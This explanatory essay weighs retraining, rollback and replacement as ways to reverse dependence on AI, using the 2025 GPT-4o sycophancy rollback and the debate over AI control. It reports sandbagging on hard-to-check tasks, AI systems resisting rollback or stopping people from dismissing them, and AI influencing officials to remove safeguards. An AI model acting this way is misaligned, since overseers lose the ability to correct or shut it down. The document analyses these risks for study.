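# Retraining, rollback and older model versions as ways to reverse dependence on AI

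## What can be done to a faulty AI system, and what dependence on it means

People who dislike an AI system's behaviour can retrain it, roll it back or replace it. Retraining alters the system, rollback puts an earlier version back into service, and replacement gives its work to a different system. An employer can replace a human expert or servant, but cannot retrain one in this sense or restore the person as they were two years ago. Optimists infer that dependence on AI is easier to reverse than dependence on people. Sceptics answer that being able to correct a system does not mean being able to do without it.

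### Weights, checkpoints and versions

The model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a very large network of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a strength, which is a number called a weight. Together the weights determine how the model responds to what someone types. A training program sets them by running examples through the model, measuring the errors and adjusting the weights to make the errors smaller. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Each checkpoint is a very large file, and rollback is possible because a company that loads the file a year later gets the same weights back.

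Training has two main stages, pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, developers run billions or trillions of examples through a model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which holds a broad range of information but does not yet behave much like a finished product. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes how the company then uses post-training to change the model's behaviour. Staff first train the base model on a wide set of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, the company scores the answers on several "reward signals" (whether they are correct, whether they are safe, whether users like them),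 and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals the company chooses, and the weight it gives each one, affect how the model behaves.

A company can repeat post-training without repeating pre-training, so it can make many versions from one base model. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o within a year of launching it in ChatGPT in May 2024, each with new post-training. Before releasing an update, OpenAI puts it through automated tests, safety tests and hands-on sessions with staff, then tries it on a small number of users.

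Several versions usually run side by side. In October 2026, ChatGPT's free users got GPT-6 Luna while Plus and Pro subscribers got GPT-6 Sol, as Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports. On 29 October, OpenAI replaced the 7 October version of Luna with one that gave shorter and less flattering answers. The newer version also made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures, and its score on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. It still made fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, which preceded both versions. A newer version can therefore be worse in an important respect, and whether rolling back helps depends on which earlier version is restored.

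Users may not know which version they have. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models request them by name, and OpenAI can switch some of those names to a different model. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company switched "chat-latest" to a new model on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. Customers who want a more stable model can request a dated version, such as the GPT-5 of 7 August 2025. The software around the weights can change too. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and Luna worse at handling images, and advised customers to rerun their tests, although the models' names had stayed the same.

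Developers eventually retire older models, meaning they withdraw them from service. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date*, OpenAI says it will generally retire models two generations back to free computing power for newer ones. Under that policy, GPT-5.6 leaves ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, about five and a half months after OpenAI released it to developers.

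### Retraining, rollback and replacement

Here, a fault is any lasting tendency of a system, as opposed to a single wrong answer, that its users or developers would reject if they saw it. For example, GPT-4o acquired a tendency to flatter in April 2025.

**Retraining** means training a model further, or training again from an earlier checkpoint, to change its behaviour. It alters the weights, so only someone who holds them can do it, and for most of the leading commercial models that means the developer. Customers have had a limited form of retraining called fine-tuning, in which they supply examples and the developer's machines produce a private variant. OpenAI is ending this. Under its retirement schedule, existing customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027, and their existing variants will shut down along with the models they are based on. Pre-training alone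 takes weeks or months for a new base model, while post-training is less work. Release dates give a rough idea of the pace. The two October versions of GPT-6 Luna came about three weeks apart, and the major updates of GPT-4o came two to three months apart on average.

**Rollback** means taking a version out of service and restoring an earlier one. The operator loads an older checkpoint, called the fallback version, and sends users' requests to it without changing any weights. This decision is the developer's too. A customer can switch back on its own only while the developer keeps the older version running.

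The GPT-4o case shows how quickly a faulty update can be rolled back. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them towards impulsive acts. It began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which lists changes to training methods as a further step. The older version gave users relief, but a later version trained with the same methods as the faulty one could have brought the flattery back.

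**Replacement** means moving the work to a different model, usually from another supplier. The customer changes only its own arrangements, not the old model, and needs nobody's permission. Changing the model name in a program takes a minute, but checking that the program still works takes much longer. OpenAI's notice periods give a rough indication of how long. The company promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires faster action, so that customers can evaluate the successor, test their software against it and complete the move. That period is for a move between models from the same supplier, and a move to a competitor's model is unlikely to be simpler.

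A quicker repair leaves the model's weights alone and changes the system around them, which includes filters, connections to other software and the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation). OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's system prompt late on the Sunday night, before the rollback began, and says that this quickly reduced much of the harm. Such a patch can be very effective, but the tendency it suppresses remains in the weights.

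Governments can also force a model out of service. On 12 June 2026, the United States ordered the developer Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. An official confirmed that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company could not check nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the controls ended on 30 June and access returned the next day.

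The government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Before the models returned, Anthropic added a classifier that spots such requests and passes them to the older Claude Opus 4.8, but it did not alter the core model, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) explains. Anthropic claims that the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of test cases. The government could take the models away within hours, but the developer still had to make the repair. European law provides a broadly similar power. The European Commission's *Article 93*, a provision of the EU's AI Act, lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*.

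All this assumes that the developer keeps the weights to itself, but some developers publish theirs for download. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can then retrain the model or return to an earlier version, and no supplier can retire it. But nobody can recall a published model, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, and its safeguards are easier to remove. A fault therefore remains in any copy that its owner has not updated.

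### Three things a person might want to reverse

Suppose that a hospital uses an AI system to schedule its operating theatres, its beds and its nurses' shifts. In March the supplier updates the model. After a few weeks the ward staff notice that patients who once missed an appointment keep drifting to the back of the queue. Nobody asked for this and nobody at the hospital would approve of it, so it is a fault. The supplier restores February's version, and from then on the new schedules are free of it. (Had February's version done the same thing, going back would have achieved nothing, and the supplier would have had to retrain.)

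Now suppose the schedules are fine, but the supplier doubles its price or announces that it will retire the product. The hospital's problem is that it relies on one particular system. Going back to February's version would not help, because it comes from the same supplier on the same terms. Another company's scheduler would help, so the hospital tests one for some months, moves its records across and cancels the old contract.

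Then the network fails for a week, and the board decides that the hospital ought to be able to run without any AI. But the two planners who used to draw up the rota by hand have retired, and none of the younger managers has ever built a theatre list. The wards also have fewer spare beds than before, because the software packs them so tightly. Neither February's version nor the competitor's product restores any of this. The hospital would have to hire people, let them practise, and accept more empty beds while they learn.

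Rollback dealt with the fault and replacement changed the supplier, but users still relied on AI in both cases. "Dependence" here means that users cannot or will not bear the consequences of doing without a system. It is a matter of degree and varies with the alternative being considered. A hospital may be able to bear leaving any one supplier but not leaving all of them. A 24-hour rollback at OpenAI is therefore good evidence about correcting faults but very little evidence about the loss of planners.

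Real complaints can be sorted the same way. When OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-5.6, one user quoted by TechRadar called it the only model usable for cybersecurity research. This user wants to keep one product, and has no complaint about the model or wish to give up AI. A handful of posts on X and Reddit can't show how common such attachment is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that relying on AI in general can weaken critical thinking and encourage "automation bias", the habit of trusting a system's output without enough scrutiny. If that evidence holds up, people gradually become less able to do without AI even when it works well and no fault prompts anyone to act.

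### The indispensable servant

In the comparison with people, a landowner has a steward who has run the estate for twenty years, knows the tenants and keeps the accounts in his own way. The landowner has the formal authority to dismiss him but never does, because the estate would be in chaos by harvest, and the steward comes to decide nearly everything. If the steward then starts to favour his cousin's farm, the landowner can reason with him or threaten him, but can't restore him to how he was five years ago or replace him with a copy.

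A more capable steward makes the landowner's position worse. The landowner sensibly hands him more of the work, and so gets less practice at it himself. Dismissing him also does more harm because the next best candidate is further behind him, whereas losing a mediocre steward means one bad season. A better steward is also harder to check. The landowner could follow a mediocre steward's books, but he may not understand why a brilliant one's arrangements work, or notice when they begin to serve somebody else.

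As AI systems become more capable, the people who use them face the same pressures as the landowner. Unlike him, they have the power to retrain, restore or replace what they depend on at will. Whether that power frees them from his position depends on the answers to four questions.

1. **Can anyone find the fault?** The hospital's staff happened to notice the drifting patients. OpenAI's tests before the GPT-4o update looked good, and some of its expert testers felt only that the model's behaviour was slightly off.
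2. **Does retraining remove the fault?** It might do so, or it might only suppress the behaviour in the situations that the developer thought to test.
3. **What does going back or switching cost?** The fallback version is older, and it falls further behind the frontier (the most capable models existing at a given date) with every new release. A different supplier's model brings months of testing. Doing without AI takes skills that may have gone.
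4. **What stays changed in the world?** Restoring old weights does not touch a system's persistent state, meaning whatever it keeps outside the weights, such as memory files, databases and settings. Nor does it give patients back the weeks they waited. For them the hospital can offer only a compensating action, a later act that offsets an earlier one that nobody can erase: an apology, say, and the next free slot in theatre.

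## The case that AI systems are easier to correct than human servants

The optimists' case comes mostly from writers who were asking whether humanity might lose control of AI altogether. They were not thinking of a hospital and its scheduler, but their claims carry over. Together they make an argument with five premises:

1. People influence each other by what they say, by training and, rarely, by acting directly on the brain. Each of these methods works better on an AI system than on a person.
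2. An operator can restore an AI system to an exact earlier state. It can therefore try many corrections on identical copies and keep the one that works.
3. This makes research on correcting AI cheap and quick, and each generation of well-controlled systems can help people control the next.
4. AI services compete and can stand in for one another, so an operator who cannot correct a system can replace it.
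5. Organisations adopt AI slowly in high-stakes work and surround it with safeguards, so they will find most faults before they rely on it for anything vital.

If all this is true, someone who depends on an AI system is much better placed than the landowner who depends on his steward. The machine-learning researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose made the claims about training, copies and successive generations. Eric Drexler described competing services, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described slow adoption. The argument can hold even if some of these claims are false, because an operator who can replace a faulty system does not need to be able to retrain it.

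### Prompting, training and direct intervention

Pope argued in 2023 that AI systems will probably be much easier to control than people, and he sorted the methods of control into three groups. One is prompting, which he defines broadly as influencing someone through what they see and hear. It includes offers, threats, arguments and emotional appeals, which is most of what an employer can do to influence staff. An operator has more of this power over an AI system because it controls everything the system receives. It can try a thousand wordings of an instruction on a system that has no record of the earlier attempts, and it can use the model's internal workings to find the most effective wording. It can also lie to the system without facing consequences.

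Parents, schools and propagandists try to train people, but they control a small part of a person's experience and hope that the brain draws the intended lesson from it. A developer chooses all of a model's training data, decides exactly what reward follows each action, and can test the result in millions of situations. People rarely intervene directly on someone's thinking, beyond getting them drunk to make them agreeable, whereas AI researchers routinely intervene on a model's internal processes. Pope compares this to an employer putting electrodes in an employee's reward centres to make them more devoted to the job.

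He also expects methods of control to improve faster for AI than for people. After each experiment, a researcher can put the model back exactly as it was and try something else. A psychologist can't do this with a volunteer, who remembers yesterday's session. A successful method is also worth more for AI because a developer can apply it to every copy of a model, whereas nobody would spend $50 million to make one person perfectly controllable.

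Pope thought it plausible that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was already about as easy to manage as a human, even though people have had millennia of practice at managing each other. He expected AI to become easier to manage than people, partly because each OpenAI assistant up to GPT-4 had been more reliably well behaved than the one before.

But such strong control worried him, because it belongs to whoever holds the weights. He feared that governments, companies and wealthy individuals would eventually be able to convert money directly into "extremely loyal intelligence". The hospital's supplier controls the scheduler more completely than any landowner controlled a steward, which is good for the hospital only as long as the supplier wants what the hospital wants.

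### Changing a system without understanding it

Belrose and Pope developed the argument in "AI is easy to control" (2023), an essay that puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They call AI systems "white boxes" because developers can read and alter every weight. The standard training method, gradient descent, calculates which small change to each weight would bring the model's output closer to what the developer wants. They argue that someone who could do the same with a brain could work out exactly which connections to adjust to change behaviour in a desired way. Parents can only use role models, rewards and punishments to influence their children, who sometimes do the opposite of what they are told.

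Developers mostly don't understand what they see inside a model, although the term "white box" suggests that they do. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes (2023) distinguishes understanding a model from having access to it. A satisfying explanation of why a model answers "apple" rather than "banana" might take decades of work, whereas the designers of an aeroplane that pitches left in thin air could probably explain the fault quickly. But a developer can look at all of a model's billions of weights and run gradient descent on them, and nobody can do either with a mouse's brain. Byrnes, who is far more pessimistic than Belrose and Pope, hopes that everyone can agree on both points.

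Access is what the optimists need. A developer can train against an unwanted behaviour without knowing what produces it, just as a doctor can prescribe a drug that works for unknown reasons. (Whether the training removes the behaviour or merely hides it is a matter for experiment.)

Byrnes is less persuaded by their account of people. He thinks children become kind because evolution gave them innate drives to fit in and imitate others, more than because adults reward and punish them skilfully. If he is right, the landowner's steward arrives with a conscience, while a developer has to build one into an AI system. So although people are harder to correct than AI systems, they may also need less correction.

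### One generation helping to control the next

Belrose and Pope extend their claim to systems more capable than any human. Developers can use the models they control now to help train and check the next ones, then use those on the ones after that. Belrose and Pope think this could continue indefinitely.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepted the reasoning on the condition that each generation is aligned with the next in a fairly strong sense, so that it passes on the aims people gave it. Developers might only manage to monitor a model closely enough to stop it from causing a catastrophe while getting a lot of useful work out of it. Such a model could still deliberately do bad work on tasks that people would find very hard to check. Supervising a more capable successor is probably that kind of task, so the model could fail to pass on people's aims when they most need it to.

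In *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, Mikhail Samin (2023) expects rewards to shape AI systems easily below a threshold somewhere around human ability, but fears that rewards will fail above it. He says he also predicted that AI systems below that threshold could oversee one another without disaster. Both sides expected this, so seeing it happen can't settle the argument.

How easily developers can correct AI depends heavily on how suddenly it improves. Pope has argued against the idea of a "sharp left turn", in which AI abruptly becomes much more powerful and departs from human values. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* reports that his essay on the subject won a $50,000 first prize from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in September 2023. If progress is gradual, each new system is only a little more capable than the ones overseeing it, and developers have a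 chance to see mistakes while they are small, which a large jump would take away.

### Employer and operator compared

The steward and the scheduler can now stand side by side.

| Lever | Employer of a person | Operator of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Instructions, pay, threats and courses, all of which the person can resist | The developer alters the weights; a customer can usually change only instructions and settings |
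| Restoration | Impossible | The developer loads an earlier checkpoint |
| Replacement | Recruitment and training, one post at a time | One new model can take over the work of every copy, after customers have tested it |
| Testing on copies | One candidate on trial, who knows it is a trial | Any number of identical copies, each with a different correction |
| Knowledge lost on dismissal | Whatever the person never wrote down | Nothing from the weights, as long as someone keeps the file |

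The optimists' case rests mostly on restoring earlier versions and testing on copies, neither of which is possible with a human servant. AI's advantage in preserving knowledge after a dismissal is smaller than it looks. A steward who leaves after twenty years takes his knowledge of the tenants and fields with him, but he may still answer questions by letter. A customer can't consult a model that its developer has switched off.

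Copying also spreads both faults and corrections more widely. A bad steward ruins one estate, while a bad update to a popular model reaches everyone who uses it within a day or two. A correction reaches them just as quickly.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The best real example of these methods in use is the GPT-4o rollback of April 2025, when OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering update three days after finishing its release.

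OpenAI published its account of the causes on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. Each had looked like an improvement on its own. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's answers. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, OpenAI had already admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

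OpenAI had removed the faulty version about three days before the fuller explanation appeared. It did not need to know why the model had changed to undo the change. If a steward turns against the tenants, the landowner has to work out or guess what went wrong before he can do anything short of dismissing him.

OpenAI's rollback worked much better than its tests. Besides running automated tests, the company had given the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's (an A/B test), and the group seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers were uneasy about the new version, but OpenAI released it because the figures were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision.

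OpenAI recognised the fault within two days, from how people used the new version and what they told the company about it. Users had also helped to cause the fault, since their thumbs-up clicks had gone into the training and the new version had passed its A/B test because users liked it. People can enjoy a single flattering answer and take longer to notice that the flattery is constant.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for flattery before each release and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It said it would now announce even subtle changes and explain their known limitations.

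Conditions for a rollback were nearly ideal because the fault showed in everyday conversation, the fallback version had been in service until that week, and one company controlled everything that needed changing. The episode is strong evidence that restoring an earlier version works. It gives little support to the claim about testing, because having a thousand identical copies to test doesn't help testers who don't know what to look for. The episode also counts against Pope's expectation of steady improvement, since the new version behaved worse than the one it replaced.

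### Competing services

An operator who can't correct an AI system may still be able to do without it. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, questions whether advanced AI needs to resemble a steward. He describes a large collection of services, each with a limited task. One translates documents, another designs circuits, a third checks the designs, and others help engineers develop new services. Developers can improve or replace one service without changing the others, and none has to become indispensable because no single system runs everything.

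Competition also lets the operator check a system's answer by putting the same question to other systems with different designs and training. Those differences would make it hard for the systems to coordinate a deception, even if each was capable of one.

The market only partly matches Drexler's picture. ChatGPT and its rivals are general systems that translate, write programs and give medical advice, and many apparently separate products run on the same few models. A customer who moves from one such product to another may find the same fault in both. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a similar worry about security in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. When many applications rely on one model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit them all, as worm writers did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

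### Fail-safes and slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. They have little confidence in training a model to behave well in every situation, or in having a person approve each decision. Either the person ends up approving decisions without scrutinising them, or the organisation loses out to a competitor that has dropped the approval step.

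Some methods for controlling AI systems come from older branches of engineering. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe default state. A circuit breaker halts a system when some measurement crosses a limit. Stock markets use circuit breakers, and regulators tightened the rules on these automatic halts after the "Flash Crash" of 2010. The principle of least privilege gives a system only the access it needs for its task. Designers can also make sure that people can undo a system's actions.

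The hospital could use all of these measures. It could keep a fixed rota for the scheduler to fall back on, and set the software to stop automatically if any group of patients starts to wait much longer than the rest. It could deny the scheduler access to the payroll and let staff cancel any booking within a day after it is made. None of this requires access to the model's weights. The customer can use most of these measures itself, whereas Pope's are mainly available to the developer. That is a considerable advantage for someone worried about depending on a supplier.

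The two authors also think that organisations will find many faults in AI before they rely on it for important work. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis from Epic, a supplier of hospital software. It seemed highly accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect broad adoption of AI to take decades. While adoption is slow, staff can still do the work in other ways, and withdrawing a bad tool causes little disruption.

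For the faults that get through, they recommend resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they note that the harmful effects of flattering chatbots surprised most observers, and conclude that institutions should prepare to react quickly rather than count on prediction. They add that keeping AI under control without first giving it the right values "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

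They have also kept working on how to tell when a system is ready for use. The Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, describes a paper they wrote with others on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The paper proposes that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. A scheduler that is right in 95% of cases can still be a poor thing to depend on if nobody can tell when it will be wrong.

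### Systems that keep learning

Testing on copies relies on the deployed system staying the same as the tested one. Byrnes doubts that this will remain true. The language models he was discussing in 2023 did not change their weights while working on an answer, but people do the equivalent all the time. Someone who thinks about a hard scientific question for ten minutes ends up with a permanently different brain, and what they learn in the first five minutes is essential to the next five. Byrnes expects the most powerful future AI to work like this. He argues that as soon as such a system has read the morning newspaper, its weights have changed and the old test results are "invalid (or at least, open to question)".

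In the comments under Byrnes's post, Belrose denied that the argument depends on AI resembling a language model. Developers can include learning in the experiment by letting a system learn for a while in several different environments and seeing how it turns out each time. Belrose granted that this kind of learning is less stable than ordinary training, but the instability damages a system's abilities as well as its values. A pessimist therefore has to explain why the values would suffer much more, and why nobody would notice during testing.

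Another commenter doubted that a newspaper could do so much harm, arguing that a researcher who had studied someone for a year, with access to their thoughts and the power to reset their memory, would still predict them quite well after they read one over breakfast. Byrnes replied that the right comparison is years of experience, during which a person's values can change a good deal. He expects people to want general-purpose systems that learn each job as they do it, much as a company founder picks up dozens of skills.

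Belrose's answer works well for short periods of learning. But to find out what three years in a hospital will do to a scheduler, a developer must either wait three years or simulate them, and a simulation contains only what its designers thought to include. Restoring an earlier version also loses more after a long period. If the scheduler picked up a bias in its first year and the staff noticed only in the third, going back to a clean checkpoint would erase two years' knowledge of the surgeons, the wards and the winter rush, the same kind of loss the landowner suffers when he dismisses his steward. Saving a copy every night would not help, because the recent copies would all contain the bias.

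What a system stores outside its weights can also change its behavior. When OpenAI investigated the GPT-4o update, it found that ChatGPT's memory of a user had made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Systems that outgrow their safeguards

The most direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress. The reply argues that the speed of adoption depends on the boldest users and hardly at all on the careful ones. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in a study the group cites, 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. One member of the group, a doctor in the San Francisco area, finds the figure believable from his own experience. Much of this use bypassed the hospitals, and so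 also bypassed the slow testing that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

The group's other example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update in July 2025 and produced abuse for hours. The operator took it down briefly, and the group says millions of people went on consulting it about matters of fact after it returned. Even a very public fault can therefore interrupt a service without making its users more careful.

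The two sides disagree less about control than their titles suggest. The AI Futures Project agrees that safeguards like these are valuable while AI is near human level, because they allow time to find something better. It also accepts that they might work indefinitely if AI never gets much beyond that level. But it expects AI to go far beyond it, and compares the safeguards to a good password, which protects against ordinary criminals but won't stop Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Intelligence agencies face opponents that capable, so they also take great care to ensure that their own staff aren't working for the enemy. By the same reasoning, a developer of very capable AI has to make sure that the system doesn't want to get round its safeguards.

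Narayanan and Kapoor have declined to answer point by point because they think the reply mostly doesn't address what they argued. On the central issue, their guide argues that many of the limits on what an AI system can do come from laws, institutions and physical equipment outside it, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. The AI Futures Project thinks a sufficiently capable system could get them removed by other means, for instance by influencing the officials who maintain them.

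In a hospital this can happen less dramatically. The limit that stops the scheduler when waiting times climb is outside the software, and the scheduler cannot change it. The board can change it, and will probably be more willing to if it relies mainly on the scheduler's own reports for information about waiting times.

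## The case that dependence outlasts the power to correct

Sceptics can grant most of what the optimists claim about retraining and rollback. They argue that the power to correct a system is of no use if people won't accept the losses that using it would cause, and that dependence increases those losses every year.

Suppose that a fault in the hospital's scheduler does £3 million of harm a year, and that running the hospital without the scheduler would cost £1 million. The board would withdraw it. Now suppose the same fault appears five years later, when the planners have left, the spare beds have gone, and doing without the scheduler would cost £10 million. The board would put up with the fault. The off switch still works just as well, but the board will tolerate ten times as much harm before using it.

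An optimist will object that this leaves out the cheaper remedies. If the supplier can restore February's version for £50,000, the board will choose that, and the £10 million doesn't matter. Sceptics therefore have to show both that AI will become indispensable and that the cheap remedies will either become expensive or fail to solve the problem. The older writers mostly didn't try to show the second point, because they were thinking about giving up machines altogether.

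### Butler and the Erewhonians

In June 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines* as a letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He observed that people were breeding machines, which were improving much faster than animals ever had. He concluded, deadpan, that machines would one day rule and that people should destroy them all immediately. Any objection that this was impossible, he wrote, would prove that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

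Being unable to give something up is too weak a test of servitude. People can't give up farming, but that doesn't make them servants of their crops. Butler himself noted that the dependence ran both ways, since machines needed people to build and repair them.

Butler made a better case in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that has got rid of its advanced machinery. In the chapter called *The Book of the Machines*, the narrator translates the treatise that persuaded its people to do so. The treatise's author is alarmed by how fast machines are changing, though he fears none that already exist. He wants to stop this change "while we can still check it", even if that means destroying machines that do no harm.

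In the next chapter, *The Machines*, he considers the objection that people will always be the masters because they discard any machine that stops serving them. This is much like the optimists' argument from competition. He answers that people can scrap a whole class of machines without suffering if they build better ones, but that they suffer when they use inferior machines or destroy machines without replacing them, because their competitors then overtake them.

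He also explains why going back doesn't return people to where they started. Steam power had allowed the population to grow. He argues that if steam suddenly disappeared, it would be as though the population had doubled with no increase in food. The hospital's missing beds are a smaller example of the same problem.

Someone can have the authority to stop a machine without being free to use it. An engine driver can stop his train at any time, but he needs his wages, so he stops only where his employers have told him to or where something blocks the line. A ward manager with permission to switch off an AI scheduler is in much the same position if she will have to explain forty cancelled operations the next morning.

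In Butler's satirical novel, the Erewhonians did go back. The treatise's author admits that people would die out within six weeks if they lost every machine and all knowledge of how to make more, so he asks only for the destruction of the last 300 years' inventions. The country settled on 271 years after several years of wrangling over whether to spare a type of mangle, a device for pressing laundry, that washerwomen relied on. The mangle was eventually condemned, and civil wars followed that nearly ruined the country. David Gillott's *Death by Mangle* describes the conflict as one between technophiles and technophobes. The novel is not evidence of what a real country would do, but Butler saw that people who agree to go back still have to agree on how far, and that everyone has some machine they want to keep.

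### Machines too fast to interrupt

The machines of Butler's day were strong but could do nothing like thinking. By 1960 computers were playing draughts, and after 10 to 20 hours of practice one program could beat the man who had written it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) used such programs to argue against the assumption that people can always interfere with what they build.

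Wiener's main reason was speed. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall, however good the brakes are. He also imagined a bottle factory that a machine runs for maximum output. The owner may go bankrupt under a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have stopped it at any time and saved money by doing so, but he didn't know that he needed to.

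This argument is separate from Butler's, since the factory owner doesn't depend on the machine in the relevant sense, but the two reinforce each other. If a fault takes six months to find, people have had six more months to rearrange their work around the faulty system, and withdrawing it is more disruptive than it would have been on the first day.

Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves. A master wants a slave to be both clever and obedient, and Wiener thought it impossible to have both completely. He supposed that many enslaved Greek philosophers must have ended up directing the less intelligent Romans who owned them, much like the steward and his landowner. The comparison is imperfect because the Greek had purposes of his own before the Roman bought him, whereas a developer has at least some influence over the purposes a model acquires.

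### "Turning them off would amount to suicide"

Bill Joy (2000) brought the argument to a wide audience in *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was troubled by a passage quoted in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He then learned that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he saw "some merit in the reasoning".

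Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people. People hand over one decision after another because the machines' decisions turn out better, without anyone deliberately surrendering power or the machines seizing it. Society grows more complicated until no human can make the decisions that keep it running. People then cannot switch the machines off, because doing so "would amount to suicide".

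Joy raised these worries with Danny Hillis, co-founder of a supercomputer company. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. But Kaczynski's argument relies on people getting used to each change.

Kaczynski's argument is weaker against a rollback. He considers switching off all the machines at once, but last year's machines could presumably keep the power stations and hospitals running. To rule that out, he would need something like Butler's point about steam, that people have built so much around the newer machines that the older ones can no longer support it. That is plausible for a version many years old, but much less so for last month's.

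### Christiano's two kinds of failure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave reasons why people might not use even the easier remedies. He told a two-part story of how an AI catastrophe could happen, and doubted that it would look like a malicious machine taking its makers by surprise.

In the first part, machine learning causes a slow catastrophe by making people much better at getting whatever they can measure. A hospital can measure waiting times and complaints more easily than whether a frightened patient who never complains has understood her diagnosis. If each update to its software improves the figures but worsens what they leave out, restoring an earlier version will make the figures worse, and the board would have to order the rollback against nearly all the evidence it has.

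The second part of *What failure looks like* describes "greedy" patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence. Training can produce these patterns, as competition does in an economy or ecosystem. They may come to dominate a system and cause it to break down suddenly.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees" that together are far more powerful than humanity. By then, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workforce could stop anyone who tried to dismiss it. Eventually, he said, "you're not going to be able to roll back those changes", because almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose a rollback, and most of them would be AI systems.

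Unlike Butler's argument, Christiano's also applies to easier remedies such as rollback, because in his scenario AI systems would usually have to carry them out. But the argument holds only if these systems object to being replaced. If they don't mind, having 100 billion capable AI workers would make a rollback easier. So Christiano's conclusion depends on a fault having spread through most of the AI workforce before anyone tries to correct it.

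### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and government even if no AI system seeks power and there is no sudden jump in AI ability.

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why institutions serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people control them explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. The other part, which they consider easier to overlook, is that institutions need people. A government that wants skilled workers and motivated soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend rights. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its security forces. They call this implicit alignment, and think it is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

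Replacing human labour weakens people's power both as consumers and as workers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to pay for labour. People can steer the economy by what they buy mainly because they are paid to work. If AI does the work, they lose that income and their choices as consumers count for less. Strikes lose their force when the employer doesn't need the strikers, and an industry that decent people refuse to work for can use AI instead.

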